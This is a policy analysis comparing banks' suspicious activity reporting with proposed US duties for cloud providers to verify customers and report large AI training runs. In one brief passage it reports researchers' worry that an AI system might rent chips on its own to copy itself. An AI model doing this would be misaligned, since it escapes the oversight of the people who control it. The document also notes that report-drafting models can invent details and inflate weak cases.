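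A separate FinCEN proposal would make missed reports more likely to be discovered. According to Sidley, whistleblowers could receive 10% to 30% of the penalties the government collects with their help. For a penalty the size of UBS's, the award would be $12.5 million to $37.5 million. An analyst whose warnings the bank overruled would have a strong reason to come forward, and the bank would have one more reason to file whenever an analyst recommends it.

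Meanwhile, Compliance Week's *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (2026) reported in December that the Financial Action Task Force and two other bodies had found the US falling short on money laundering. The evaluation, FATF (2026), was based on a visit in March, before FinCEN published its proposal, so it doesn't cover the new approach. It still makes it harder to argue that the US can safely relax its supervision.

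K2 Integrity suggests judging the rule by whether it leads to better-targeted reports and helps investigators disrupt crime, rather than by whether banks and examiners argue less. That is the right test, but agencies would first have to record which reports they use. Without those records, it would be hard to tell whether a fall in filings after 2027 meant that banks had become more selective or had stopped looking for suspicious activity.

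### Sorting after the reports arrive

In the Netherlands, firms report "unusual" transactions and the financial intelligence unit decides which are suspicious. In 2022, the unit received about 1.9 million reports and declared about 92,000 transactions suspicious, or roughly 5%.

The other 95% stay in the unit's database, which investigators can't search. The unit can compare them with new police data later and release a transaction when it finds a match. If the landscaper had lived in Utrecht, his wire could have stayed in the database until the police began to investigate the trading firm. The reports keep most of their value as records, while far fewer officials can browse the affairs of people nobody suspects. This answers part of the privacy objection to the American database.

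The filter is less good at alerting police to new suspects, because it relies heavily on matches with people and companies they already know about. A report on a launderer with no record is therefore more likely to stay among the 95% that aren't released. The filter also works only if the unit can keep up with the reports it receives.

In 2017 Germany moved its financial intelligence unit from the federal police to the customs service and gave it the job of filtering reports before they reached prosecutors, but the unit could not keep up. The number of reports rose from about 60,000 in 2017 to about 337,000 in 2022. The unit began to pick out reports that matched certain risks instead of working through all of them in the same depth. Prosecutors in Osnabrück investigated whether the unit's staff had illegally held back reports of crimes, and searched the finance and justice ministries in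 2021. The next year it emerged that the unit had a backlog of more than 100,000 reports, and its head left.

A law passed in 2023 gave the unit an explicit legal basis for sorting by risk. Until then, its staff had been in much the same position as the Ohio officer. They risked little by passing on a worthless report, but could face a criminal investigation for holding back an important one. Permission to leave things out therefore matters for the people who receive reports as well as those who write them. The main objection to sorting by risk is that a low-scoring report may be the only trace of a serious crime. Checking a random sample of low-scoring reports would show how often that happens.

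Britain has concentrated on reducing requests for consent. A bank can carry out a transaction on a suspect account without asking for consent if the amount is below a threshold, which Britain raised from £250 to £1,000 in January 2023 and to £3,000 in 2025. A 2023 law also lets a firm hold back only the money it suspects, so if £500 in a £20,000 account is suspicious, the firm can release the other £19,500.

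These changes reduce delays for customers and give officials more time for the larger requests. They do little to reduce the total number of reports, because a firm that no longer has to ask for consent must usually still file an ordinary SAR about its suspicion. A drop in consent requests would therefore mostly mean that firms were filing ordinary SARs instead.

The British unit also replaced its online form in 2023 with one that collects more information in separate fields. Structured fields make reports easier to search and sort by computer, and a filer may be less likely to leave out details such as an account number. But they can't fix a report from a firm that has no reason for suspicion to give, and missing reasons were a common weakness in the Law Commission's sample.

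### Charging for reports

No country is known to charge banks for each suspicious activity report or fine them for needless ones, so the theoretical case for fees has never been tested directly.

Australia comes closest to charging firms for reports of suspicion. The levy that pays for its financial intelligence unit has depended partly on how many reports of large cash transactions and international transfers a firm files, but it doesn't count reports of suspicion. British firms also help pay for the system, but their Economic Crime Levy depends on revenue, so filing another report doesn't increase it.

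Their caution is understandable, because a fee would look like a charge for helping the police. No minister would want to explain after a terrorist attack that a bank had saved money by not filing a report.

Under present penalties, a fee would also have to be very high to change the officer's decision. Because filing costs only about $15 more than not filing, an officer who fears a million-dollar loss now files whenever the risk of that loss is above one in 65,000. A $100 fee would raise that threshold only to about one in 8,700. To stop her from filing at a risk of one in 1,000, the fee would have to be about $985, and a firm that sends 200,000 reports a year would then pay nearly $200 million. Even if the government returned the money to the industry, the firms that file most would fight the plan. Reducing the officer's fear of a fine for one honest mistake looks much easier.

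### Software that sorts alerts

Banks have had more success with software that selects which transactions trigger an alert. Machine learning systems search for combinations of features shared by past suspicious cases, so they can flag a deposit that is unusual for a landscaper without flagging a larger one that is normal for a restaurant.

HSBC and Google reported in 2023 that Google's system had found two to four times as much suspicious activity as the bank's previous system, with over 60% fewer alerts. If that result held elsewhere, analysts could spend more than twice as long on each alert without more staff. But HSBC was Google's customer, and the bank's own staff judged what was suspicious. The figures don't measure how many of the additional cases involved crime.

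Academic work has the same limit. In 2020, Martin Jullum and colleagues trained a model on data from DNB, Norway's largest bank, to predict which transactions the bank would report. It did better than the bank's existing approach. They also found that leaving out alerts that staff had investigated and then dismissed, as developers often did, could make such a model worse. A model like this can save analysts a great deal of time, but it learns to reproduce the bank's own reporting decisions.

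Regulation has slowed banks in changing their anti-money-laundering software. Bank supervisors published guidance in 2011 on checking the models that banks rely on, and banks complain that examiners apply it to anti-money-laundering systems too. In its 2026 proposal, FinCEN agreed that such checks may be too burdensome and a poor fit, and promised to work on the problem with the bank regulators. It also wrote that responsible experiments with new technology would not, by themselves, put a bank at greater risk of enforcement. That leaves open what happens to a bank if its new software reveals a thousand cases the old software missed.

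### Software that writes reports, and software that reads them

A language model can turn an analyst's notes and a list of transactions into a narrative within seconds. Hill and Davidson want banks to be free to use AI throughout their programmes, and FinCEN's proposal lists generative AI among the tools it encourages. There are fewer measured results for AI-drafted reports than for alert sorting. Vendors mostly publish figures for time saved, which don't show whether an investigator learns more from the report.

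Some officers have good grounds for suspicion but explain them badly. A model could improve their drafts by flagging a missing date or an unnamed foreign firm. But it can also add a detail that isn't in the file, and such errors are unusually hard to catch in a secret report.

Faster drafting also makes filing more tempting. By FinCEN's figures, filing a report takes about twice as long as writing up a decision not to file. If software more than halves the time for a report and the bank still writes up its decisions not to file by hand, filing becomes the quicker way to close a case. Banks can avoid this by using software for both, or by writing only the short note that the October 2025 answers allow when they don't file.

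More reports would do less harm if the government could read them all. At five minutes each, reading the 4.8 million SARs of fiscal 2025 would take 400,000 hours, or about 200 people working full time for a year. A language model could do it for a small fraction of the cost. It could pick out the reports that give a specific reason for suspicion, connect the landscaper's report with one that another bank filed on the same trading firm, and set aside the thousands that say only that a deposit was unusual. That would undo some of the damage from defensive filing, because a bank's doubts often show in what it writes.

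Weak reports would be harder to spot if software wrote every narrative. A model asked to justify a report will tend to make a weak case sound strong, so a reader who relies on tone or detail would end up sorting reports by the quality of each bank's software. The units that receive reports would have to give more weight to evidence that is harder to embellish, such as the transactions themselves and links between reports from different banks.

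Automated reading also doesn't add investigators to follow up on what it finds. If it selected only the best 1% of a year's SARs, investigators would have 48,000 leads, about 17 times the number of investigations IRS-CI opened in fiscal 2025.

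## What reports on AI training runs have been proposed?

Since 2023, researchers, the Commerce Department and members of Congress have proposed ways for the US government to learn about large AI training runs. A training run is one continuous computation in which an AI model learns from data. Many developers rent chips for this from cloud companies, or "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS) providers, so most of the proposals give these companies the role that banks play in suspicious activity reporting. None has yet led to a general duty for American cloud providers to report a customer's training run, but a rule of November 2026 requires some companies to find out who is using advanced chips in overseas data centres.

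### What a cloud provider can and can't see

If a software company registered in Singapore rented 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips from an American provider for 90 days, the provider would know who signed the contract, which account paid, how many chips the customer had and for how long. Providers bill by the chip-hour, and Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that providers can convert chip-hours into a total number of computing operations.

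The Singapore order comes to 43.2 million chip-hours. An H100 can carry out just under 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, so the order could yield at most about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. But chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% of their maximum speed, they would carry out about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The US government's proposals of 2024 used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which is between these two totals, so the provider can't tell from the bill alone whether its customer has crossed it.

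Network traffic gives further clues. Thousands of chips training one model constantly exchange intermediate results, so traffic between the machines is heavy and regular. Little data enters or leaves the data centre once the customer has loaded the training data. A finished model that answers users' questions instead receives a steady stream of small requests from outside. These patterns can overlap. In some kinds of training, the model writes many answers and learns from the ones that score well, and writing answers is the same work as serving users. A large scientific simulation can also keep thousands of chips busy and constantly exchanging data.

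The provider normally can't see the training data, the run's purpose or the model's abilities. Under the definition in the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), an IaaS customer "has control over the operating systems, storage, and any deployed applications". A run that trains a model to predict the shapes of proteins and one that trains it to break into computers can use the same chips for the same number of weeks. The developer has to test a model to find out what it can do, and the provider doesn't see those tests. The provider may see more if it also manages the customer's software.

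A provider may also see only part of a run. If the Singapore company rents half its chips elsewhere, which is less efficient but possible, each provider sees a customer half as large. If the company is a reseller, the provider may not know who the real developer is. And some of the largest developers train models in their own data centres, where no outside provider can see the runs.

### A know-your-customer scheme for computing power

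Egan and Heim took their idea from the know-your-customer (KYC) duty in banking, which requires firms to verify a customer's identity before or while serving them. Microsoft had already suggested something similar for AI.

Under this scheme, the government would set a threshold in total computing operations, high enough that most customers would fall below it. Providers would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, keep records and look for fraud. They would report to the government any customers that "match government-specified 'high-risk' profiles", and the government could require providers to deny access to some of those customers. The Commerce Department would work out the details with the industry and enforce them.

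A bank has to decide for itself what is suspicious, but under this proposal the government would describe the customers it wants to hear about. How much judgement the provider needs would depend on the profile. Checking whether a customer is on an export blacklist takes very little judgement. If the profile were "a new company with no visible business and a very large order", the provider would have to make much the same judgement as the bank did about the Ohio landscaper.

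Egan and Heim preferred this scheme to a ban on renting chips to Chinese customers. A provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time, whereas a chip can't be recalled once it has been shipped to China. They feared that a ban would cost American providers business while China built up its own supply. They also wanted the government to review the threshold regularly. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to build an equally capable model, so a fixed threshold would miss more and more of the models it was meant to catch.

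Egan and Heim also wanted providers to use the identity checks to make sure that each customer was a legitimate legal entity, because they worried that an AI system might one day try to rent chips on its own, for example to copy itself.

They argued that the scheme requires no sacrifice of privacy, because providers already know how much computing each customer uses. The provider would learn nothing new, but a report would give the information to the government, and American privacy law treats that disclosure as a separate step.

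### Foreign customers' training runs

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department to propose reporting requirements for cloud providers. The department published its proposed rule on 29 January 2024. The rule's two main provisions would require providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report those customers' large training runs.

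The identity check would have applied to every foreign customer, however small, including those on free trials. Before opening an account, the provider would have had to collect the customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. It would also have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer or exercised substantial control over it. The rule would not have applied if the customer and all these owners were American.

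Section 7.308 would have required a provider to report any transaction with a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model that might help someone carry out cyberattacks or similar abuses. The report would have been due within 15 days of the transaction, or of the provider having "knowledge" of it. It would have included the customer's name, the estimated number of operations, the expected dates of the run, the type of chip and the measures protecting the model from theft.

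"Knowledge" had the same meaning as in export law, where it includes awareness of a high probability. Officials can infer this from a company's deliberate disregard of the facts. Like a bank with "reason to suspect", a provider therefore couldn't have escaped the duty by refusing to look.

The definition of a reportable model was harder to apply, because it depended on abilities that the provider can't see, such as finding software vulnerabilities or producing disinformation. Commerce planned to publish technical conditions later, and any model that met them would count automatically. Until then, Biden's order set the conditions, which were a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and a cluster of chips capable of 10²⁰ operations a second.

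If the Singapore company kept its chips for longer than 90 days, it would pass 10²⁶ operations after about 146 days at 40% of maximum speed. But 20,000 H100s can perform only about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a fifth of what the second condition required, so the company could have trained for years without meeting both conditions.

A bank must keep a SAR secret from the customer, but the rule required a cloud provider's identity-check programme to include a way to "notify its customers about the disclosure of identifying information". A customer who knew about a disclosure could correct mistakes in it, but could also move a dubious project elsewhere.

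The rule drew its penalties from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions. The maximum civil fine is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a cloud contract worth $80 million, the civil fine could reach $160 million. A wilful violation can lead to a criminal fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison.

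President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The identity checks were also based on a January 2021 order, so Commerce could still have finished that part of the rule. A March 2025 copy of AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, still listed the whole rule as a proposal.

### Reports from the developers themselves

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, proposed collecting reports from developers instead. American companies would have had to report every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would have had to report those too. The bureau would then have sent the companies questions to answer within 30 days.

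A developer knows most of what its cloud provider can't see. The bureau planned to ask developers how they protected their models from theft and how the models had performed in safety tests. A developer with something to hide may leave it out of its report. A cloud provider's report on the same run could expose the omission, but the two 2024 proposals hardly overlapped, because the January one covered foreign customers and the September one American companies.

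The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industry. It had tested the questions in a pilot survey earlier in 2024. Anyone who wilfully fails to comply with such a survey can be fined $10,000 or imprisoned for a year. The fine is small for a company that can afford a run of 10²⁶ operations. This proposal also depended on Biden's order, and the bureau had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order.

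The European Union's AI Act does impose a duty of this kind. The developer of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks after training passes 10²⁵ operations, or after the developer knows that it will. Running the chips at 40% of maximum speed, the Singapore company would pass that threshold in about 15 days. It would then have to notify the Commission if it planned to offer the model in Europe, regardless of who owned the chips.

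### A duty to identify customers, or permission to report them?

Two texts from Congressman Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, again focus on cloud providers. The first is a January 2026 draft bill, the House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026). It would direct the Commerce Department to require providers to "verify the identity of their foreign customers". Providers would have to pass the verification to the intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, "if an entity associated with a specified foreign entity is using their IaaS product".

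The draft's term "specified foreign entity" comes from the tax code, where it covers companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, among others. Although the draft's title mentions training AI models, the reporting duty doesn't depend on training or on size. A Chinese shop that kept its website on an American cloud would trigger a report. Commerce would have to bar a customer only if it found that the customer was using the service for malicious cyber activities.

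The draft sets no deadline for the reports, includes no penalty and no legal protection for providers, and leaves the details to regulations due within 180 days. It would also require Commerce to tell Congress each year what share of cloud customers are specified foreign entities, and what share of those have malicious intent. Those figures would help in judging how many of the reports concerned harmless customers. The text has no bill number, and the committee's name is left blank.

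The second text deals with a legal obstacle, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which generally bars a company that offers computing services to the public from giving the government a customer's data or records without legal process, such as a warrant or subpoena. The act allows exceptions, for example if the customer consents or someone's life is in danger. If the American provider suspected that its Singapore customer was a front for a Chinese developer, it could close the account, but it would take a legal risk by telling the Commerce Department why.

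The same obstacle would have complicated the January 2024 rule, since a department ordinarily can't create an exception to a statute by regulation. But the emergency-powers law behind that rule protects people who comply in good faith, so providers might have been safe from lawsuits anyway.

Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, announced the Cloud Security Act on 26 June 2026. They described it in conflicting ways. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), it would let providers "voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services" to the Commerce Department. In the same release, Moolenaar said it "will require them" to protect their products by verifying who their users are. The Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer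 Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) repeats Moolenaar's sentence but also describes the bill as giving providers the tools to report misuse.

The official record supports Gottheimer's version. The formal title of the House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), H.R. 9546, begins "To provide for exceptions for notifications to the United States Government". The record links the bill to the two subsections of the Stored Communications Act that list when a provider may disclose a customer's data and records. The House also sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee, which handles privacy law, on 30 June.

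Moolenaar's description fits the January draft better, and the two texts may have been confused. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* reported that the June bill, which did not yet have a title or number, would require know-your-customer rules. The article described this requirement in almost the same words as the January draft's title.

Of these proposals, the Cloud Security Act is the most similar to the SAR in what prompts a report, because the provider would report based on its own suspicion. But the provider would not be legally required to report.

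### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

For years, export law mostly didn't cover rented chips. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one abroad.

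The Remote Access Security Act would change the law to close this gap, letting BIS require licences for remote access to controlled technology and penalise violations. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill doesn't itself require reports, though BIS could presumably make them a condition of a licence. It has a Senate companion, S. 3519, and FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, was still endorsing it as a bill in late June.

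In January 2026, BIS also issued a rule in the Federal Register that allows a buyer in China to receive certain chips only if it uses "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

In November, the government went further without waiting for Congress, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This rule gets around the old opinions by regulating the chips instead of their rental. A company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. Those companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Exporters and data centres must carry out "robust due diligence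 on their customers", including on who owns or controls them.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. At 40% of maximum speed, 760 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore applies to far smaller customers than the training reports proposed in 2024 would.

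Suppose the Singapore company's 20,000 chips are in Malaysia and its parent company is in Shanghai. The customer is about 26 times over the threshold, so whoever supplies the chips needs a licence. If the data centre takes on this customer after getting the chips, it needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

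A licence application gives the government information about a customer, but it isn't a report on a training run and doesn't depend on suspicion. The rule has a separate reporting condition for chips sent to American-owned companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it covers the shipments, not how the chips are used.

The licence requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. This exemption may be difficult to apply because it depends on what the customer is using the chips for, which a data centre normally can't see. The data centre would have to ask the customer for evidence or trust what the customer tells it.

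The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how the rule counts chips across linked data centres.

### The proposals compared

Size, identity and suspicion each appear as triggers, but only the Cloud Security Act relies mainly on the provider's suspicion.

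| Proposal | Who reports | Trigger | Duty or permission | Recipient | Deadline | Penalty | Protection for the filer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, 2023 | Cloud providers | Size, then a "high-risk" profile | Duty | Commerce | To be designed with industry | To be designed; Commerce would enforce | Antitrust guidance on sharing information |
| Commerce, January 2024 (not final) | Cloud providers | Foreign customer and size of run | Duty | Commerce | 15 days | Up to twice the transaction's value or more; prison if wilful | Good-faith compliance under the emergency-powers law |
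| Commerce, September 2024 (not final) | Developers and cluster owners | Size | Duty | Commerce | Quarterly; 30 days for answers | $10,000 or a year in prison | Confidentiality, and immunity for complying |
| Gottheimer's draft, January 2026 | Cloud providers | Customer's identity | Duty | Intelligence agencies and CISA | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | None in the text |
| Cloud Security Act, June 2026 (in committee when introduced) | Cloud providers | Suspected misuse by customers tied to US adversaries | Permission | Commerce | None, as reporting is voluntary | None for staying silent | Exception to the privacy law |
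| Commerce, November 2026 (in force) | Chip exporters and data centres, by applying for a licence | Customer's headquarters and size | Duty | Commerce | Before the transfer; 90 days for existing services | Export-control penalties | The licence, if granted |

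## Would reports on AI training runs repeat the banks' experience?

American officials cited suspicious activity reports as a model when they planned duties for cloud companies, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, replied that they were a bad or at least incomplete model. Cloud providers would have some advantages over banks, such as exact records of how much computing power each customer uses. But the activity they were looking for would be rarer, and they would have less time to find it.

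### Few targets among many customers

As an invented example, suppose American providers rent out large clusters of chips 10,000 times a year, and ten of those rentals are of real concern, for example because a front company is training a model for a hostile army. The providers report nine of those ten and 5% of the harmless rentals. The government would then receive about 509 reports, of which nine (1.8%) would involve rentals of real concern.

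Now suppose the duty covers a million ordinary accounts, of which 20 are of concern, and the providers are just as accurate. They would file about 50,000 reports, and 18 would be right. The government would find twice as many dangerous customers, but would have to read nearly 100 times as many reports.

| Invented case | Of concern | Reports | Correct reports | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
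| 10,000 large rentals | 10 | 509 | 9 | 1.8% |
| The same rentals, with only 0.5% of harmless ones flagged | 10 | 59 | 9 | 15% |
| The same rentals, with all ten and 20% of harmless ones flagged | 10 | 2,008 | 10 | 0.5% |
| A million accounts | 20 | 50,017 | 18 | 0.04% |

When dangerous customers are this rare, the share of harmless customers that providers flag matters far more than the share of dangerous ones they catch. The 20% row shows how defensive filing could lead frightened providers to find one more dangerous rental but send about 1,500 more reports. If a first look takes two hours, one person could read the 509 reports in half a year, while the 50,000 would take 50 people a full year.

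Official estimates of the number of customers are wide enough to include both cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2024 proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, estimates that identity checks would affect between 25 and 1,837 providers. Each would open 100 to 1,000 accounts a year that needed a check, for a total of 2,500 to 1.8 million. The high figure counts every telecommunications reseller in the country, though most probably resell no cloud services. The low figure assumes only 100 new foreign customers a year per provider, which seems far too few for Amazon or Microsoft, since the checks would have covered free trials.

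Cloud providers would probably find it harder than banks to recognize suspicious activity. Banks come across fraud every day, but a provider might go years without a customer starting a dangerous training run, so its staff and software would have almost no real cases to learn from. A reporting rule should make up for this by covering few customers.

### How large is a large training run?

The January 2024 proposal defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", which could include a student's homework. The proposal narrowed its scope by the kind of model being trained. According to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which reproduces the text, the main category was models with "at least tens of billions of parameters" (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) that also performed well at dangerous tasks.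 But the rule would also have covered a model that "otherwise has technical parameters of concern", a phrase that could be read very broadly until Commerce explained it.

A floor of one billion parameters would cover far more customers than one of tens of billions. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, and a developer needs at least 20 tokens per parameter. The number of operations therefore rises with the square of the model's size. The table assumes H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed and a price of $2 per chip-hour.

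| Floor | Operations | Chips and time needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 chip for 3.5 days | $170 |
| 20 billion parameters | 4.8 × 10²² | 100 chips for two weeks | $68,000 |
| EU notification threshold | 10²⁵ | 20,000 chips for 15 days | $14 million |
| Threshold in the 2024 US proposals | 10²⁶ | 20,000 chips for 146 days | $140 million |

Thousands of university groups and small companies can spend $170 and many can spend $68,000, but very few can spend $14 million. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. The total must have grown since then, and the count leaves out secret runs. It also includes models that American companies trained in their own data centres, which no cloud provider would have reported under a rule on foreign customers. *Trends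 in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above this threshold by the end of 2028.

A reporting duty that started at 10²⁵ operations would therefore produce perhaps dozens of reports a year, and officials could read every one. The hypothetical case of 10,000 large rentals implies a much lower threshold.

A cloud provider can't see how many parameters a customer's model has, but it can count chip-hours, so it can have a clearer trigger for reporting than a bank has. It loses this advantage if the trigger depends on what the customer uses the chips for. The 2024 proposal covered any transaction that "results or could result" in training a covered model, and almost any customer with enough chips could train one, even if it only wanted to run a model for users. ITIF correctly adds that banks see the content of transactions,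 while cloud providers generally don't see their customers' content. This is a difference of degree, since the Ohio bank saw the landscaper's deposits without learning where the cash came from.

### Fines for silence, or no fines at all

Under the January 2024 proposal, a provider that knew or should have known about a covered transaction and didn't report it would have broken the rules and could have been fined twice the value of the contract. It could also have been punished for false statements, but not for an honest report on a harmless customer. The same imbalance leads banks to report when in doubt.

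A provider has more reason than a bank to hesitate, however, because its large customers are worth so much. Suppose it earns $16 million in profit on an $80 million contract and thinks a report has a 10% chance of driving the customer away. Reporting then costs it $1.6 million on average. If failing to report could bring a $160 million fine, the provider gains by reporting only if it thinks the chance of that fine is above 1%. The Ohio officer was weighing a fine against only a few dollars' worth of extra work, so a far smaller risk was enough to make her file. Cloud providers would therefore over-report their largest customers less than banks do, but could behave much like banks with small ones.

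If the law permits reports but doesn't require them, as the Cloud Security Act would, there may be too few. The bill would reduce the legal risk of reporting but wouldn't give providers a reason to look for suspicious behaviour. ITIF says firms may be reluctant to search for abuse on their own systems because finding it can increase their liability. Voci (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, says the same of small providers.

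Suppose providers looked closely at only a tenth of the 10,000 large rentals and reported half of what they flagged. The government would receive about 25 reports a year, and in most years none of them would concern a dangerous customer. Officials could easily mistake the small number of reports for a sign that few customers were dangerous.

Even a simple reporting duty needs some enforcement. Egan and Heim note that regulators didn't enforce the reporting duties of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied, although banks at the time had to report large cash transactions, which takes no judgement. In 1985 a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports.

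### Reading a report before the run ends

A bank has 30 days to report suspicious activity after detecting it, and the report may still be useful years later. A report on a training run loses much of its value when the run ends, because the customer can then copy the finished model elsewhere.

If the Singapore company's provider became suspicious on day 10 of a 15-day run and had 30 days to file, as banks do, the report could arrive on day 40, more than three weeks after the run had ended. In a 90-day run, the same report would leave 50 days to act, but only if somebody read it promptly.

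The 2024 proposal gave providers only 15 days to report a run. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024), it also covered runs that a provider knew were very likely to happen. A provider that signed a contract for a covered run could therefore have had to report it before the run began. But if the customer rented through a foreign reseller, the reseller had 15 days to tell the provider, and the provider had until day 30 to tell Commerce, by which time a short run could easily have finished.

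Speed is a bigger problem for cloud computing than for banking, but a cloud provider can switch off the chips, whereas a bank can't recall a wire that has already left the country. This helps only if an official decides in time that the provider should switch them off. Even then, the customer may have saved copies of the half-trained model.

Reports on training runs are also much better suited to stopping large projects than to stopping hackers, though the 2024 proposal was meant to stop both. Voci cites a security firm's finding that in 2023, attackers who had broken into one computer took an average of 62 minutes to move to others on the same network. Even a report due within 15 days could come too late to stop such an attack.

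### Who would read the reports, and what would providers hear?

FinCEN has decades of experience with financial reports, and hundreds of agencies can search them. Cloud reports have no such readers yet. ITIF doubts that anyone in the government has the staff and expertise to analyse them, and the proposals differ on who should receive them.

Weak reports on training runs would also gain less from being kept in a large searchable database than weak bank reports do. Investigators search bank reports for names because many ordinary crimes leave traces in bank accounts. Far fewer investigations will depend on who rented chips two years ago. An old report could still help, for example by showing that a newly exposed front company had rented chips from three other providers. But reports on training runs would mostly have to be useful as immediate warnings.

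Government feedback should be easier to give to cloud providers than to banks. More than 11,000 firms file SARs, while Commerce's core group of cloud providers has about 25 members. With a few hundred reports a year, an official could tell each provider what became of every report. The 2024 proposal would also have let Commerce send follow-up questions and required providers to answer within 15 days, so a provider that received questions would have known that somebody had read its report.

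Knowing what counts as a correct report is harder. Banks can sometimes learn that a court convicted their customer, but a large training run is usually legal, and the danger may depend on what the customer does with the model a year later. If the government's evidence comes from spies, officials may not be able to share it. Providers could therefore expect more frequent answers than banks get, but not necessarily clearer ones.

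### The case for reports based on suspicion

Fixed thresholds go out of date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system that could pause AI development. It supports thresholds but expects better training methods to make any fixed number obsolete. Customers can also split a project between providers to stay below the threshold.

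A provider that can act on suspicion doesn't have to wait for lawmakers to change the threshold. Egan and Heim suggest that the government list signs of high-risk customers, such as unclear funding, large flows of data to a country of concern, or a request for much more computing power than today's leading models need. If the Singapore company had no website, no known researchers and $80 million from an unnamed investor, most people would want someone to ask questions, even though its order falls short of 10²⁶ operations.

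But some of the suggested signs would also apply to many harmless customers. One is that a director or senior manager has current ties to a research institution in a country of concern, which must be true of many ordinary technology firms in Asia. If providers have to report every sign, they will file a great many reports. If they have to weigh the signs against each other, they will be in the same position as the Ohio officer.

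In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security sought a middle way by asking companies which "red flags" should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a covered model. With a short published list, providers would know what to look for and officials could check afterwards whether they had looked, but dishonest customers would also learn what to hide.

### The case for automatic notices

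Under the alternative, a provider would send a notice whenever a customer's use passed a set threshold, whether or not anything looked wrong. This resembles a currency transaction report (CTR) more than a SAR. ITIF confuses the two when it gives cash transactions above $10,000 as an example of what banks must report as suspicious. The mistake matters because the CTR is in some ways the better model. The notice requires no judgement, and an inspector can compare it with the provider's bills. A provider can't protect itself by sending extra notices, since it isn't required to report customers below the threshold.

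Al Ramiah and colleagues favour computing thresholds as a trigger because they are objective and apply before a dangerous model exists. Parts of the industry also prefer them to a vaguer duty. BSA, a software trade group unrelated to the Bank Secrecy Act, asked Commerce to require AI reports only above a very large, defined amount of computing, such as 10²⁶ operations. Voci asked for the same number, limited to advanced chips under export control and to a set period, for example three months. He argues that size, chip type and time are normally all a provider can see. Both speak for companies that would rather file few reports, so their choice of a very high number isn't surprising, but the argument about what providers can see is still correct.

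Voci's three-month limit is useful because without it, a customer that used 5,000 chips steadily to answer users' questions would pass 10²⁶ operations after about 19 months and trigger a notice without training anything. But the limit also makes the threshold depend on how many chips a customer uses at once. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s at 40% of their maximum speed. The Singapore company could run its 20,000 chips for 146 days, pass 10²⁶ operations and never trigger a notice. A six-month limit would catch that company and still exclude the customer with 5,000 chips.

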